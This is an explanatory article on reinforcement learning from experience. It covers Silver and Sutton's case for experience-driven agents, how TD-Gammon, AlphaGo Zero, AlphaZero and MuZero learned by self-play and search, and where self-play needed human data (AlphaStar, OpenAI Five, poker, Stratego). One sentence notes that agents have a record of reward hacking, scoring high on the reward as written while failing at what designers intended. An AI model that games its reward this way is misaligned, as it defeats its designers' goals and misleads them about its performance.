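# Can AI agents that learn from their own experience become superhuman? How they work, what holds them back and how forecasters judge them

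## What it means to learn from experience, and why some expect it to surpass humans

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher reward. Its training data is its own experience, the record of what it did and what followed. Game-playing programs that learned this way equalled or exceeded human performance at backgammon, chess, Go and several video games. The large language models behind today's chatbots got most of their breadth by learning to predict human-written text, and their developers added RL afterwards.

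Some researchers expect AI to go well past human ability only when experience becomes the main source of training data. David Silver and Richard Sutton make the best-known case for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Silver led reinforcement learning (RL) at Google DeepMind and worked on its game programs, including AlphaGo. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern RL and co-wrote its standard textbook.

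### The loop of action and reward

The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes an RL agent as one that acts in an environment, observes its state, receives rewards, and must learn from these how to maximise its total reward. One example is a heating controller whose environment is a house and the weather. Every hour, the controller receives an observation (the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the time) and takes an action (turning the heating on or off). The reward might be −1 for each hour of heating, to represent the fuel bill, and −5 if the kitchen is cold between seven and eight, when the family has breakfast. One morning is an episode, meaning a single attempt from start to finish. The controller's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that gives each action a probability.

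Suppose the kitchen takes an hour to warm up and then stays warm until eight. At six o'clock heating costs 1 and brings nothing within the hour, so a controller that compared only immediate rewards would leave it off and lose 5 at breakfast. A value function deals with this. It estimates the total future reward to be expected from a situation s:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow, E is the average over what might happen under the current policy, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

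Nobody gives the controller these values. One way to learn them is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton published in 1988. After each step the program compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the next situation, s′, and moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Set α to 0.1 and γ to 1, and start every estimate at zero. The first cold breakfast lowers the value of "cold kitchen at seven" from 0 to −0.5, the second to −0.95 and the third to about −1.36. At that point an hour of heating at six, for a cost of 1, has become the better choice. The controller has learned to preheat, at the price of three cold breakfasts. (It also has to try the heating at six now and then to find out what happens, which is what RL researchers mean by exploration.)

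Imitation learning would train the same network on a log of when the householder had switched the heating on. The resulting controller would work tolerably from the first day. But if the householder always switched the heating on at seven, so would the controller, because its training score measures only agreement with the log. Training a language model to predict the next word is imitation learning on an enormous scale, and a model with only this training is called a base model. RL from human feedback falls between imitation and learning from experience, because the model generates its own answers but is rewarded according to how people rate them.

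### Superhuman at a task, and superintelligent

A system is superhuman at a task if it does better than the best humans at that task under stated conditions, such as the rules and the time allowed. A superintelligent system does better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so a chess program can be superhuman at chess without being close to superintelligent. Superintelligence is close to what the mathematician I. J. Good in 1964 called an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in jefftk, 2026, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). Learning from experience is not the only proposed route to superintelligence. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, lists four: larger models and more data, shifts to new technical paradigms, better coordination among agents,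 and AI that improves AI.

Silver and Sutton move between the two ideas. They write of "truly superhuman intelligence", but in their conclusion they promise capabilities beyond any human's in "many domains", which is a much weaker claim. An agent could have many superhuman skills and still fall short of superintelligence if it isn't superhuman at the work for which nobody has found a usable reward.

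They do mention one way that narrow learning could lead to broad abilities. The "reward is enough" hypothesis, which Silver, Sutton and two colleagues published in 2021, is that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward, since even a simple goal may require many skills if the environment is complex enough. The heating controller also has a simple goal, but it can learn only about heating because its environment is a house with one switch.

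### The case for experience

Set out as premises, the argument of the 2025 paper runs roughly as follows.

1. The human data that could still improve a strong AI system is running out.
2. Imitating humans cannot uncover what humans do not know.
3. The data an agent generates by acting gets better as the agent does.
4. The world contains enough measurable signals to serve as rewards.
5. So agents that learn mainly from experience will pass humans in many fields.

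Silver and Sutton claim that most of the sources good enough to improve a strong agent in mathematics, coding and science are used up or soon will be, not that text is running out in general. This seems plausible, since a strong mathematician gains little from another beginner's textbook, but the paper calls the slowdown in progress demonstrable and gives no measurement of it. To judge the claim, it would help to know how much of the improvement in newer models comes from more human text and how much from RL.

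They argue that human raters limit an agent, since it cannot learn a better strategy if the rater fails to see that it is better. They see a similar limit in imitation and illustrate it with a thought experiment. An agent that had learned to reason from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these stages by testing ideas against the world, which a pure imitator never does.

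A model trained on the writing of thousands of specialists, however, may combine knowledge that no single one of them has, so the limit set by human data may be higher than the limit of any one human. The paper leaves some room for this, since it claims only that imitation "in isolation" has not reached superhuman intelligence across many important topics and likely cannot. Two kinds of evidence are relevant: comparisons between game programs that started from human games and programs that started from random play, and experiments on whether RL lets a language model solve problems that its base model could not solve in any number of tries.

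The premise about self-generated data probably matters most, because it explains why experience should keep improving an agent after human data has stopped helping. A stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never meets, so its data gets harder as it improves. In self-play, where the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the agent, the opponents improve too. AlphaZero, which learned board games this way, is the standard example. Silver and Sutton add AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check them. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by humans, then generated a hundred million more, and it reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton say "predominantly" from experience because AlphaProof also learned from those human proofs.

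The paper argues that developers can't simply have programs write more training data, because an improving agent soon outgrows any fixed procedure for producing it. Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's, raises a different objection in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with him and Sutton. He argues that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good, and that for a drone that steers by echolocation like a bat, only an expert who had already worked out much of the problem could do so. Programs that write and select their own practice problems are the obvious test of his claim. Games in which self-play left an agent with blind spots test the wider assumption that an agent's data improves along with its results.

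Silver and Sutton want rewards to be grounded, meaning that they come from measured consequences in the environment rather than a person's advance judgement of the action. Their candidates include exam results, resting heart rate, energy consumption, profit and carbon dioxide levels. People can still supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty. An expert's prediction from the recipe that the cake will be tasty is not grounded.

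Such signals are plentiful, but it is harder to know whether maximising them will produce what people want. Agents have a record of reward hacking, in which they score high on the reward as written while failing at what their designers wanted. One proposal is a reward that adapts to the user's feedback, though its proponents concede that it comes with no guarantee.

The conclusion also assumes that experience can be collected cheaply and quickly enough, which is not among the premises. A Go program can play millions of games in simulation, but a new drug still has to go through trials in real patients. Silver and Sutton raise this point but count it as a safety benefit, because it limits how fast AI could improve itself. It is equally a reason to expect slower progress wherever no good simulator exists. The relevant evidence for this assumption is what RL training costs and how the gains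 grow with spending.

### What would change, and why games were not enough

The paper describes agents with four features. Each agent would live in a stream, a continuous sequence of actions and observations lasting months or years, whereas language models have mostly handled short, separate conversations. Its actions and observations would be grounded in the environment, so it would run code, operate computers and read sensors as well as talk to people. Its rewards would also be grounded in the environment. Its reasoning would not have to follow human patterns, because it could learn from experience how to think and could plan with a world model, a learned predictor of what its actions will cause.

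RL had produced strong game players for decades, but according to Silver and Sutton, those successes came in simulators, on closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward. They say the methods never carried over to open-ended problems, where many rewards seem possible and none is well defined. Then language models arrived with competence across a huge range of tasks, and the field largely dropped learning from experience. Silver and Sutton argue that the field thereby lost agents' ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They think this ability can now be combined with the breadth of language models, since agents have begun to operate ordinary computers and RL has begun to work on open-ended reasoning.

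Their own examples only partly support this. AlphaProof learned from a proof checker's feedback. The other system they cite, DeepSeek's R1, is a language model that improved at reasoning through RL on problems with known answers, such as mathematics. Like the games, both had a verifiable reward, meaning one that an automatic check computes. They are good evidence that self-generated data can improve an agent, but much weaker evidence that this works where no such check exists.

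### Three versions of the programme

Researchers who want agents to learn from experience disagree about where to start and where the experience should come from. The large AI laboratories start with a base language model trained on human text and add RL. They have the model attempt problems in short episodes, often with verifiable rewards, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine the network's behaviour) so that successful attempts become more likely. The weights usually stay fixed once the model is in use.

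Silver has chosen not to start from human data. According to company records cited by Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, was formed in November 2025, and he became a director in January 2026 after leaving Google DeepMind. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Reuters's Muvija M reported that the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed led the round, with money from Nvidia, Google and the British government, and that it was Europe's largest seed financing to date. In a June statement, the company described its goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge, from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience and "without relying on human data".

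The company has disclosed little about where that experience will come from, but Fast AI Jobs' listing *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes* suggests that the agent will train in artificial worlds. Three of the six senior people who joined in September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, according to Kahn. By early December 2026, no research result from the company had appeared in the news.

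Sutton and Javed want agents that learn from the real world and never stop. They left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's startup, to found Oak Lab in July 2026, as The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* (2026) reported. Their methods use each new piece of experience once, as it arrives, and keep no archive of old data for retraining. The lab's name echoes Sutton's OaK design, which *The Oak Architecture* describes as an agent whose components all learn continually. The long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed concedes in the Sequoia Capital interview that this is impossible with current technology, because just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts, but he hopes for it in five to ten years. Sequoia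 also co-led the lab's funding round, which Javed announced in November, with Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners. Cole (2026), in *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*, could not establish the amount.

Oak Lab accepts the use of human data. Sutton says in the same interview that there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge", and Javed says developers can do as much pre-training as they like. They object that language models' weights stop changing afterwards. Requiring the weights to keep changing is stricter than the 2025 paper's definition. Under a footnote in that paper, an agent counts as learning by RL even if it adapts only through the feedback in its current context, with no change to its weights.

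The sharper disagreement is over simulation. Sutton and Javed defend the "big world hypothesis," which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent can only approximate it, and must keep adjusting the approximation to whatever part of the world it is in. Sutton concludes that any simulation is "microscopic" next to the real world. Javed accepts that agents should learn from simulators, provided they build the simulators themselves from their own experience and can correct them when they are wrong. If Sutton and Javed are right, an agent that grows up in worlds designed by engineers will run into the same gap between simulation and reality that Silver and Sutton blamed for holding back the game programs. The case for simulated worlds is mostly practical. They run faster than real time, and mistakes in them do little harm.

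Oak Lab has published research on a component, but not yet on an agent. Its first post is about stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights. This method attributes each error to all the weights, so the network learns noise along with the signal. The lab proposes replacing it with NetworkIDBD, which The Next Web describes as learning which signals predict something and giving credit only to those. In the lab's own tests, NetworkIDBD found the real pattern where the standard method failed.

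## How self-play and search took board-game programs past human players

Silver and Sutton's case depends on an agent's data improving as the agent does, and this has worked best in board games. Between the early 1990s and 2019, programs learned backgammon, Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) mainly by playing against themselves, and they matched or surpassed the best human players. Their developers published the algorithms and match results in enough detail to show why the learning worked and what it needed.

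### TD-Gammon

The forerunner was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program Tesauro created at IBM in the early 1990s. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that takes in a position and estimates the outcome of the game. On each turn, the program scores every position it could legally move to and picks the best one. It plays both sides this way and learns by the same temporal-difference method as the heating controller, with the result of the game as its only reward.

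The network's weights started out random, and early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned the basics, such as hitting exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board position played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features, which encode concepts that experts use. The improved program lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players in late 1991, and a later version lost by a single point over 40 games to the former world champion Bill Robertie. According to the wiki article *TD-Gammon*, that later version had played 1.5 million games against itself, and in 1998 the program lost a 100-game series to the world champion by only 8 points. So TD-Gammon roughly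 equalled the best humans, with some help from human knowledge, but did not clearly pass them.

Tesauro thought the dice were part of the reason TD-Gammon worked. They lead to positions the program would not have chosen, so it explores automatically. In a game without chance, self-play can settle into a narrow set of positions and produce a terrible strategy that looks fine against itself, as researchers had already seen in checkers and Go. But dice also make deep search impractical, because each turn has several hundred possible continuations. A Go program would need another source of variety, but it could look much further ahead.

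### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo looked ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and mostly explores the promising ones. Two neural networks guided the search. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by RL. It trained a value network to predict the winner, using games that the policy network had played against itself. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. That result later became a test case for AI forecasters.

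AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that starts from random weights and takes only the stones on the board as input. The program had the rules and scoring method built in, and it used the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value. It learned everything else about good play from its own games.

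### How the loop improves without a teacher

For a position s, the network has two outputs. One is p, a probability for each move. The other is v, an estimate of the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Every simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at each step choosing the move a with the highest score:

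Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a so far. P(s,a) is the network's probability for that move before any search, known as the prior. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and Σ_b N(s,b) is the total for all moves b available in that position. The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to moves with a high prior or few visits. When the walk reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program adds the value to the averages along the path. If the game is over at that point, the program takes the value from the rules instead.

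Once the search is finished, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new policy, π. For the first 30 moves of a game the program picks its move at random according to π, which does some of the work that dice did for TD-Gammon. After that it plays the most visited move. The game ends with a result z, which is +1 if the player to move in s went on to win and −1 if not. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a loss:

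l = (z − v)² − π·log p + k‖θ‖²

Here (z − v)² is the squared error in the predicted result. The term −π·log p sums −π(a) log p(a) over all moves, and it is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The last term, scaled by a small constant k, penalizes large weights, which helps prevent overfitting. The updated network guides the next round of searches, and the loop repeats.

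Suppose a position offers three moves. The network favours A, but looking ahead would show that C is best. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every visit to a move return the same value, set c to 1, count an untried move's Q as 0, and break ties in favour of the higher prior. Following the formula gives these counts:

| Move | Network's prior | Value found by search | Visits after 10 simulations | Visits after 100 simulations | New training target |
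|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.1 | 8 | 19 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.0 | 2 | 7 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0 | 74 | 0.74 |

The first ten simulations follow the network's preferences and never try C. But C's score rises with every visit to A or B, and on the twelfth simulation the search tries C and finds that its value is 0.4. From then on, C gets most of the visits. After 100 simulations, the three moves have similar scores of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.41. Scores normally get closer together as a search goes on (*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, 2026).

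By the search's values, a player who followed the network's prior would average 0.10 from this position, and one who followed the new target would average 0.315. Suppose the network had predicted v = 0.1 and the player went on to win. The squared error is 0.81. The policy term is 1.89, and it would fall to 0.72 if the network matched the target exactly. Training moves the network only slightly toward the target, but the next time a similar position comes up, C starts with a higher prior, so the search concentrates on it sooner and has more simulations left for the moves that follow.

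*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) explains why visit counts make a good target. They approximate the policy that maximises average value minus a penalty for moving away from the network's prior. The penalty shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so a long search relies more on its own results and less on the prior. The paper also shows that with few simulations, a good move with a low prior may get no visits. In the example, a search that stopped after ten simulations would have taught the network never to play C. AlphaGo Zero's developers reduced this risk by running long searches and mixing random noise into the priors for the current position.

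Search improves the policy as long as the value estimates are accurate enough, according to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023). Those estimates come from the same network that the search is supposed to improve, but the process isn't circular because the network trains on the actual result of each game, a win or a loss. Positions near the end should be the easiest to get right, and once the network evaluates them correctly, searches from earlier positions can build on them. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the effect as a small gain in each round, which makes the next round's games better training data.

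### With and without human games

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days on 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the original match. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. The table compares the versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

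| Program | Human games in training | Hardware during play | Elo | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui, 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

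The 100–0 score is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because the two programs also differed in many other ways. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero's newer type of network alone added more than 600 Elo points, and that combining the policy and value networks added around 600 more.

They also ran a fairer test, in which both players had the same kind of network. They trained one network to predict human experts' moves, and it got 60.4% of them right, more than earlier programs. It started out stronger than the self-taught player and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. This is direct evidence, at least for Go, of the limit that Silver and Sutton see in imitation.

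AlphaGo Master learned from human games first, then trained with the same RL algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, and beat the strongest professionals 60–0. Starting from human games did not prevent it from becoming superhuman through RL. AlphaGo Zero was stronger still, but it is hard to tell how much of its lead came from dropping human games, because Master also kept the older programs' hand-made features and rollouts (quick, rough playouts to the end of the game). Master is a closer precedent than AlphaGo Zero for AI laboratories that start from human text and then add RL.

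Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from searching during play. When it skipped the search and chose the move with the highest probability, its rating dropped to 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's.

### One algorithm for three games

AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess and shogi. Its developers removed the techniques that relied on Go's symmetry, allowed for draws, and used almost the same settings for every game. They also dropped AlphaGo Zero's safeguard of using a new network for self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the best network so far. AlphaZero always used its latest network for self-play.

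The first report, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), lists 44 million training games for chess and 24 million for shogi, with 800 simulations per move. Its Go run took 21 million games and 34 hours. The final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), gives training times of about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The chess run used 5,000 TPUs to generate games in parallel, and a single chip would have needed about five years.

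In chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, winning 155 and losing 6. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, and 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, and still won the match when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. These opponents were all programs, so the case for calling AlphaZero superhuman is that they were themselves stronger than human champions.

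AlphaZero is a general method, but DeepMind used it to train a separate network for each game, and no network could transfer its skill to another game. For example, a network trained on shogi can't play Go well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

### MuZero

AlphaZero's search needed the exact rules to determine which moves were legal, what position each would lead to and when the game was over. MuZero replaced these rules with a learned model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe its three learned functions in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. The first turns the observed board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers inside the network. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third predicts the policy and value for each hidden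 state, as AlphaZero's network did for each board position.

The model is trained only to predict the rewards, the values and the search's move choices several actions ahead. Its hidden state therefore doesn't have to resemble a board, and can leave out any detail that doesn't affect those predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also played 57 Atari video games, where earlier planning programs had done badly. Its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the previous best method in 42 of the games. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger with searches up to a hundred times longer than those it had trained with. In Atari, longer searches stopped helping at around 100 simulations, possibly because the learned model was less accurate there.

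MuZero searched without being given the rules, but it still had to learn from real games. In those games, the environment enforced the rules, listed the legal moves for the current position and provided the score. For Atari, MuZero trained on 20 billion frames, which would take more than ten years to play at normal speed. Another version ran new searches on old games to get fresh training targets. It used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and reached a median of roughly seven times the human score.

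### Trading training for search

An agent can use computing power for training, which improves its network, or for search during play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far one can replace the other in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. Hex suits this because the board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages of training, and played the snapshots against one another. An existing program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes set the top of the scale of playing strength.

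Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three. The gains were smooth, with no sudden jump that might have suggested a key insight. The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step up in board size. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar relationships in Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that developers can use such curves to work out in advance the best network size for a given amount of compute.

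On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training let the agent play equally well with about 15 times less search, until it was hardly searching at all. Jones had expected that gaining strength through search during play would take much less computation than gaining it through training, and offers an explanation for why the two came out so close. A search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them. Because training is done once but search is repeated on every move, the better choice depends on how much the agent will be used. These results come from one simple game on small boards, where perfect play is within reach. They show that training can replace search, and that the rate can be predictable, but the figure of 15 may not hold elsewhere.

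### What people learned from the programs

Human experts learned strategy from these programs, which suggests that the programs did more than calculate faster than people. TD-Gammon, for example, changed how experts open a backgammon game. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", which leaves a piece exposed in the hope of quickly building a strong position. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the two rearmost pieces instead. A few top players tried this after Robertie published the analysis in 1992, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from tournaments, according to Tesauro.

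AlphaGo Zero first rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals play, then moved on to variations they had not known. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners study early, surprisingly late in its training.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero systematically. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that accompanied particular plans in its search, and kept those that were missing from human games and helped another AI system choose better moves. They then turned these patterns into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four got better at finding its moves in positions based on the same ideas. In one position, most players would continue a kingside attack by capturing a pawn with the rook, but AlphaZero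 retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

This study had only four players and measured their agreement with AlphaZero on selected positions, not their tournament results. Still, it is good evidence that self-play had produced some chess knowledge that was new to experts and that they could understand once they saw it.

### The conditions that made it work

AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game, so its search could follow any line of play and compute the resulting position. MuZero showed that an agent can learn a substitute for the rules, but it trained in environments that followed fixed rules and could be restarted as often as needed.

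**Fast and safe simulation.** AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second during its three-day run. Someone who played one game of Go a day would need more than 13,000 years to play as many games as it did in those three days. Mistakes in simulated games also do no harm, which is important for an agent that begins by moving at random. Tesauro saw in 1995 that this kind of simulation would be hard to reproduce outside games. A trading program, for example, has only a fixed amount of market history to learn from.

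Even in Go, defining an unambiguous winner took some care. Human scoring rules do not give a clear result if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory, and a beginner program often stops too soon. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a version of the rules that a computer can apply to any final position. The result leaves no room for reward hacking as long as people only want the program to win.

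These board games have two players with opposed interests. What is good for one is equally bad for the other, so a single number describes a position for both. The search can evaluate each move against the opponent's strongest reply, and with enough simulations its estimates converge on the position's value under perfect play. In games with partners, or with several rivals who might form alliances, the best move depends on how the other players behave, and copies of the program may be a poor guide to that. MuZero's Atari results show that RL with search can work without an opponent, but then the game's designers have to supply the challenge.

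**Opponents at the right level.** A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and learns nothing about which moves were better than others. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the learner and equally strong, so wins and losses are both common and researchers don't have to design a curriculum. But the copy also shares the learner's blind spots and seldom exploits them. Researchers have since found serious weaknesses of this kind in Go programs that beat every human professional.

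## Games in which self-play needed human data or left weaknesses

Researchers have also tried self-play in games that lack some of the advantages of chess, shogi and Go. Some have hidden information or thousands of decisions per game, and others have several players who need to cooperate. In some of these games, self-play did badly without human data.

### Strategies that go in circles

A program that learns rock-paper-scissors by training only against its latest copy can go in circles. If the copy always plays rock, the program learns to play paper. The next version learns scissors, and the one after that goes back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, which looks like progress, even though the fourth version is identical to the first.

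Fictitious play, a method from 1951, instead trains the program against the average of all its past versions. After one rock, the best reply is paper. After one rock and one paper, it is still paper, which wins half the time and draws the other half. Scissors becomes the best reply only once paper makes up a larger share of the history. The program still rotates through the three moves, but in longer and longer runs, and the moves' overall shares approach a third each. That mixture is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Even an opponent who knows the mixture in advance can only break even on average.

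StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time, has many cycles of this kind. An early attack can beat a player who invests in the economy, strong defences can stop the early attack, and the investor can outgrow the defender. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how DeepMind dealt with these cycles in its AlphaStar system by training twelve agents together in a league.

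Three of these were main agents, one for each of the game's races. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past members of the league, with the hardest opponents coming up most often. An opponent that a main agent beat with probability x was drawn with a weight of (1 − x)^p. With p = 2, an opponent it beat 30% of the time would come up 49 times as often as one it beat 90% of the time. The remaining 15% of games were against opponents the main agents had forgotten how to beat and agents that had exposed the main agents' weaknesses.

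The other nine agents looked for those weaknesses. Three "main exploiters" trained against the main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that would beat the whole league. An exploiter didn't have to be a good all-round player. The league kept saved copies of its agents and accumulated almost 900 players over 44 days. In a smaller experiment, an agent trained by plain self-play also achieved a high rating, but it was more likely to lose to its own earlier versions.

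AlphaStar also needed human games, mainly for exploration. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. It is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps needed to use them well. AlphaStar therefore began by imitating 971,000 games between fairly strong players, which placed it above 84% of humans. During RL, training penalized it for departing from this imitation policy and sometimes rewarded it for following a human player's build order.

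In tests on one map with one pairing of races, Vinyals and colleagues found that the agent reached an Elo rating of 1,540 with all the human data but only 149 with none, below the 418 of the game's "Very Easy" built-in opponent.

The final AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. Google DeepMind, in *AlphaStar* (2019), described it as the first AI to do this in a popular esport without restrictions on the game. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked players, but more than a hundred people were ahead of it, so it was not superhuman. It played under anonymous accounts, which gave opponents little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well it would hold up in repeated play.

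### Other ways to supply human knowledge

OpenAI trained its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, without human games. Dota 2 is a battle between two teams of five, and the program makes about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with roughly 150 moves in a game of Go. Berner, Brockman and colleagues report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that training lasted ten months and used 770 petaflop/s-days of computing. One petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The program played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

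OpenAI built human knowledge into the reward and the interface. Team members who knew the game wrote a reward that credited things like collecting resources as well as winning, and these extra rewards were important for successful training. Hand-written scripts set the order in which heroes bought items. OpenAI also restricted the game to 17 of its 117 heroes and removed items that let a player control several units at once.

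In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then played 7,257 games against the public over four days and won 99.4% of them, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. It lost 42 games, to 29 different teams. These results are good evidence of superhuman play in the restricted game. OpenAI later trained an even stronger agent from scratch in two months, using about a fifth as much computing. The new agent beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games.

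Agents can learn some real-time games with much less help. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with plain self-play and a reward only for winning or losing. Generals.io is a strategy game with hidden information, though much simpler than StarCraft or Dota 2. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. So agents don't always need human examples or a hand-made reward to learn long games with hidden information. AlphaStar's problem was that random exploration almost never led to a useful new strategy.

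### Hidden information

A chess player can look for the best move in a position, but in poker the value of a move also depends on what the player would have done with other cards. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a player bets another 100 on the last round, with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. An opponent who calls risks 100 to win 200. If a third of such bets are bluffs, calling wins 200 a third of the time and loses 100 the rest of the time, which averages out to zero, the same as folding. The opponent should always fold if the player bluffs less often than that, and always call if the player bluffs more often.

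Poker programs are therefore designed to play close to a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent can gain from knowing their strategy. They may win less from weak players than a program designed to exploit particular mistakes, but they are safer against strong players. By 2018, programs such as Libratus had beaten top professionals at two-player poker.

The usual methods need more computation as the number of possible hidden situations grows. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible starting hands, while Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepMind's DeepNash, which learned an approximate equilibrium by self-play without using search. Google DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three rank on Gravon,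 the largest online Stratego platform, but the best human players remained stronger.

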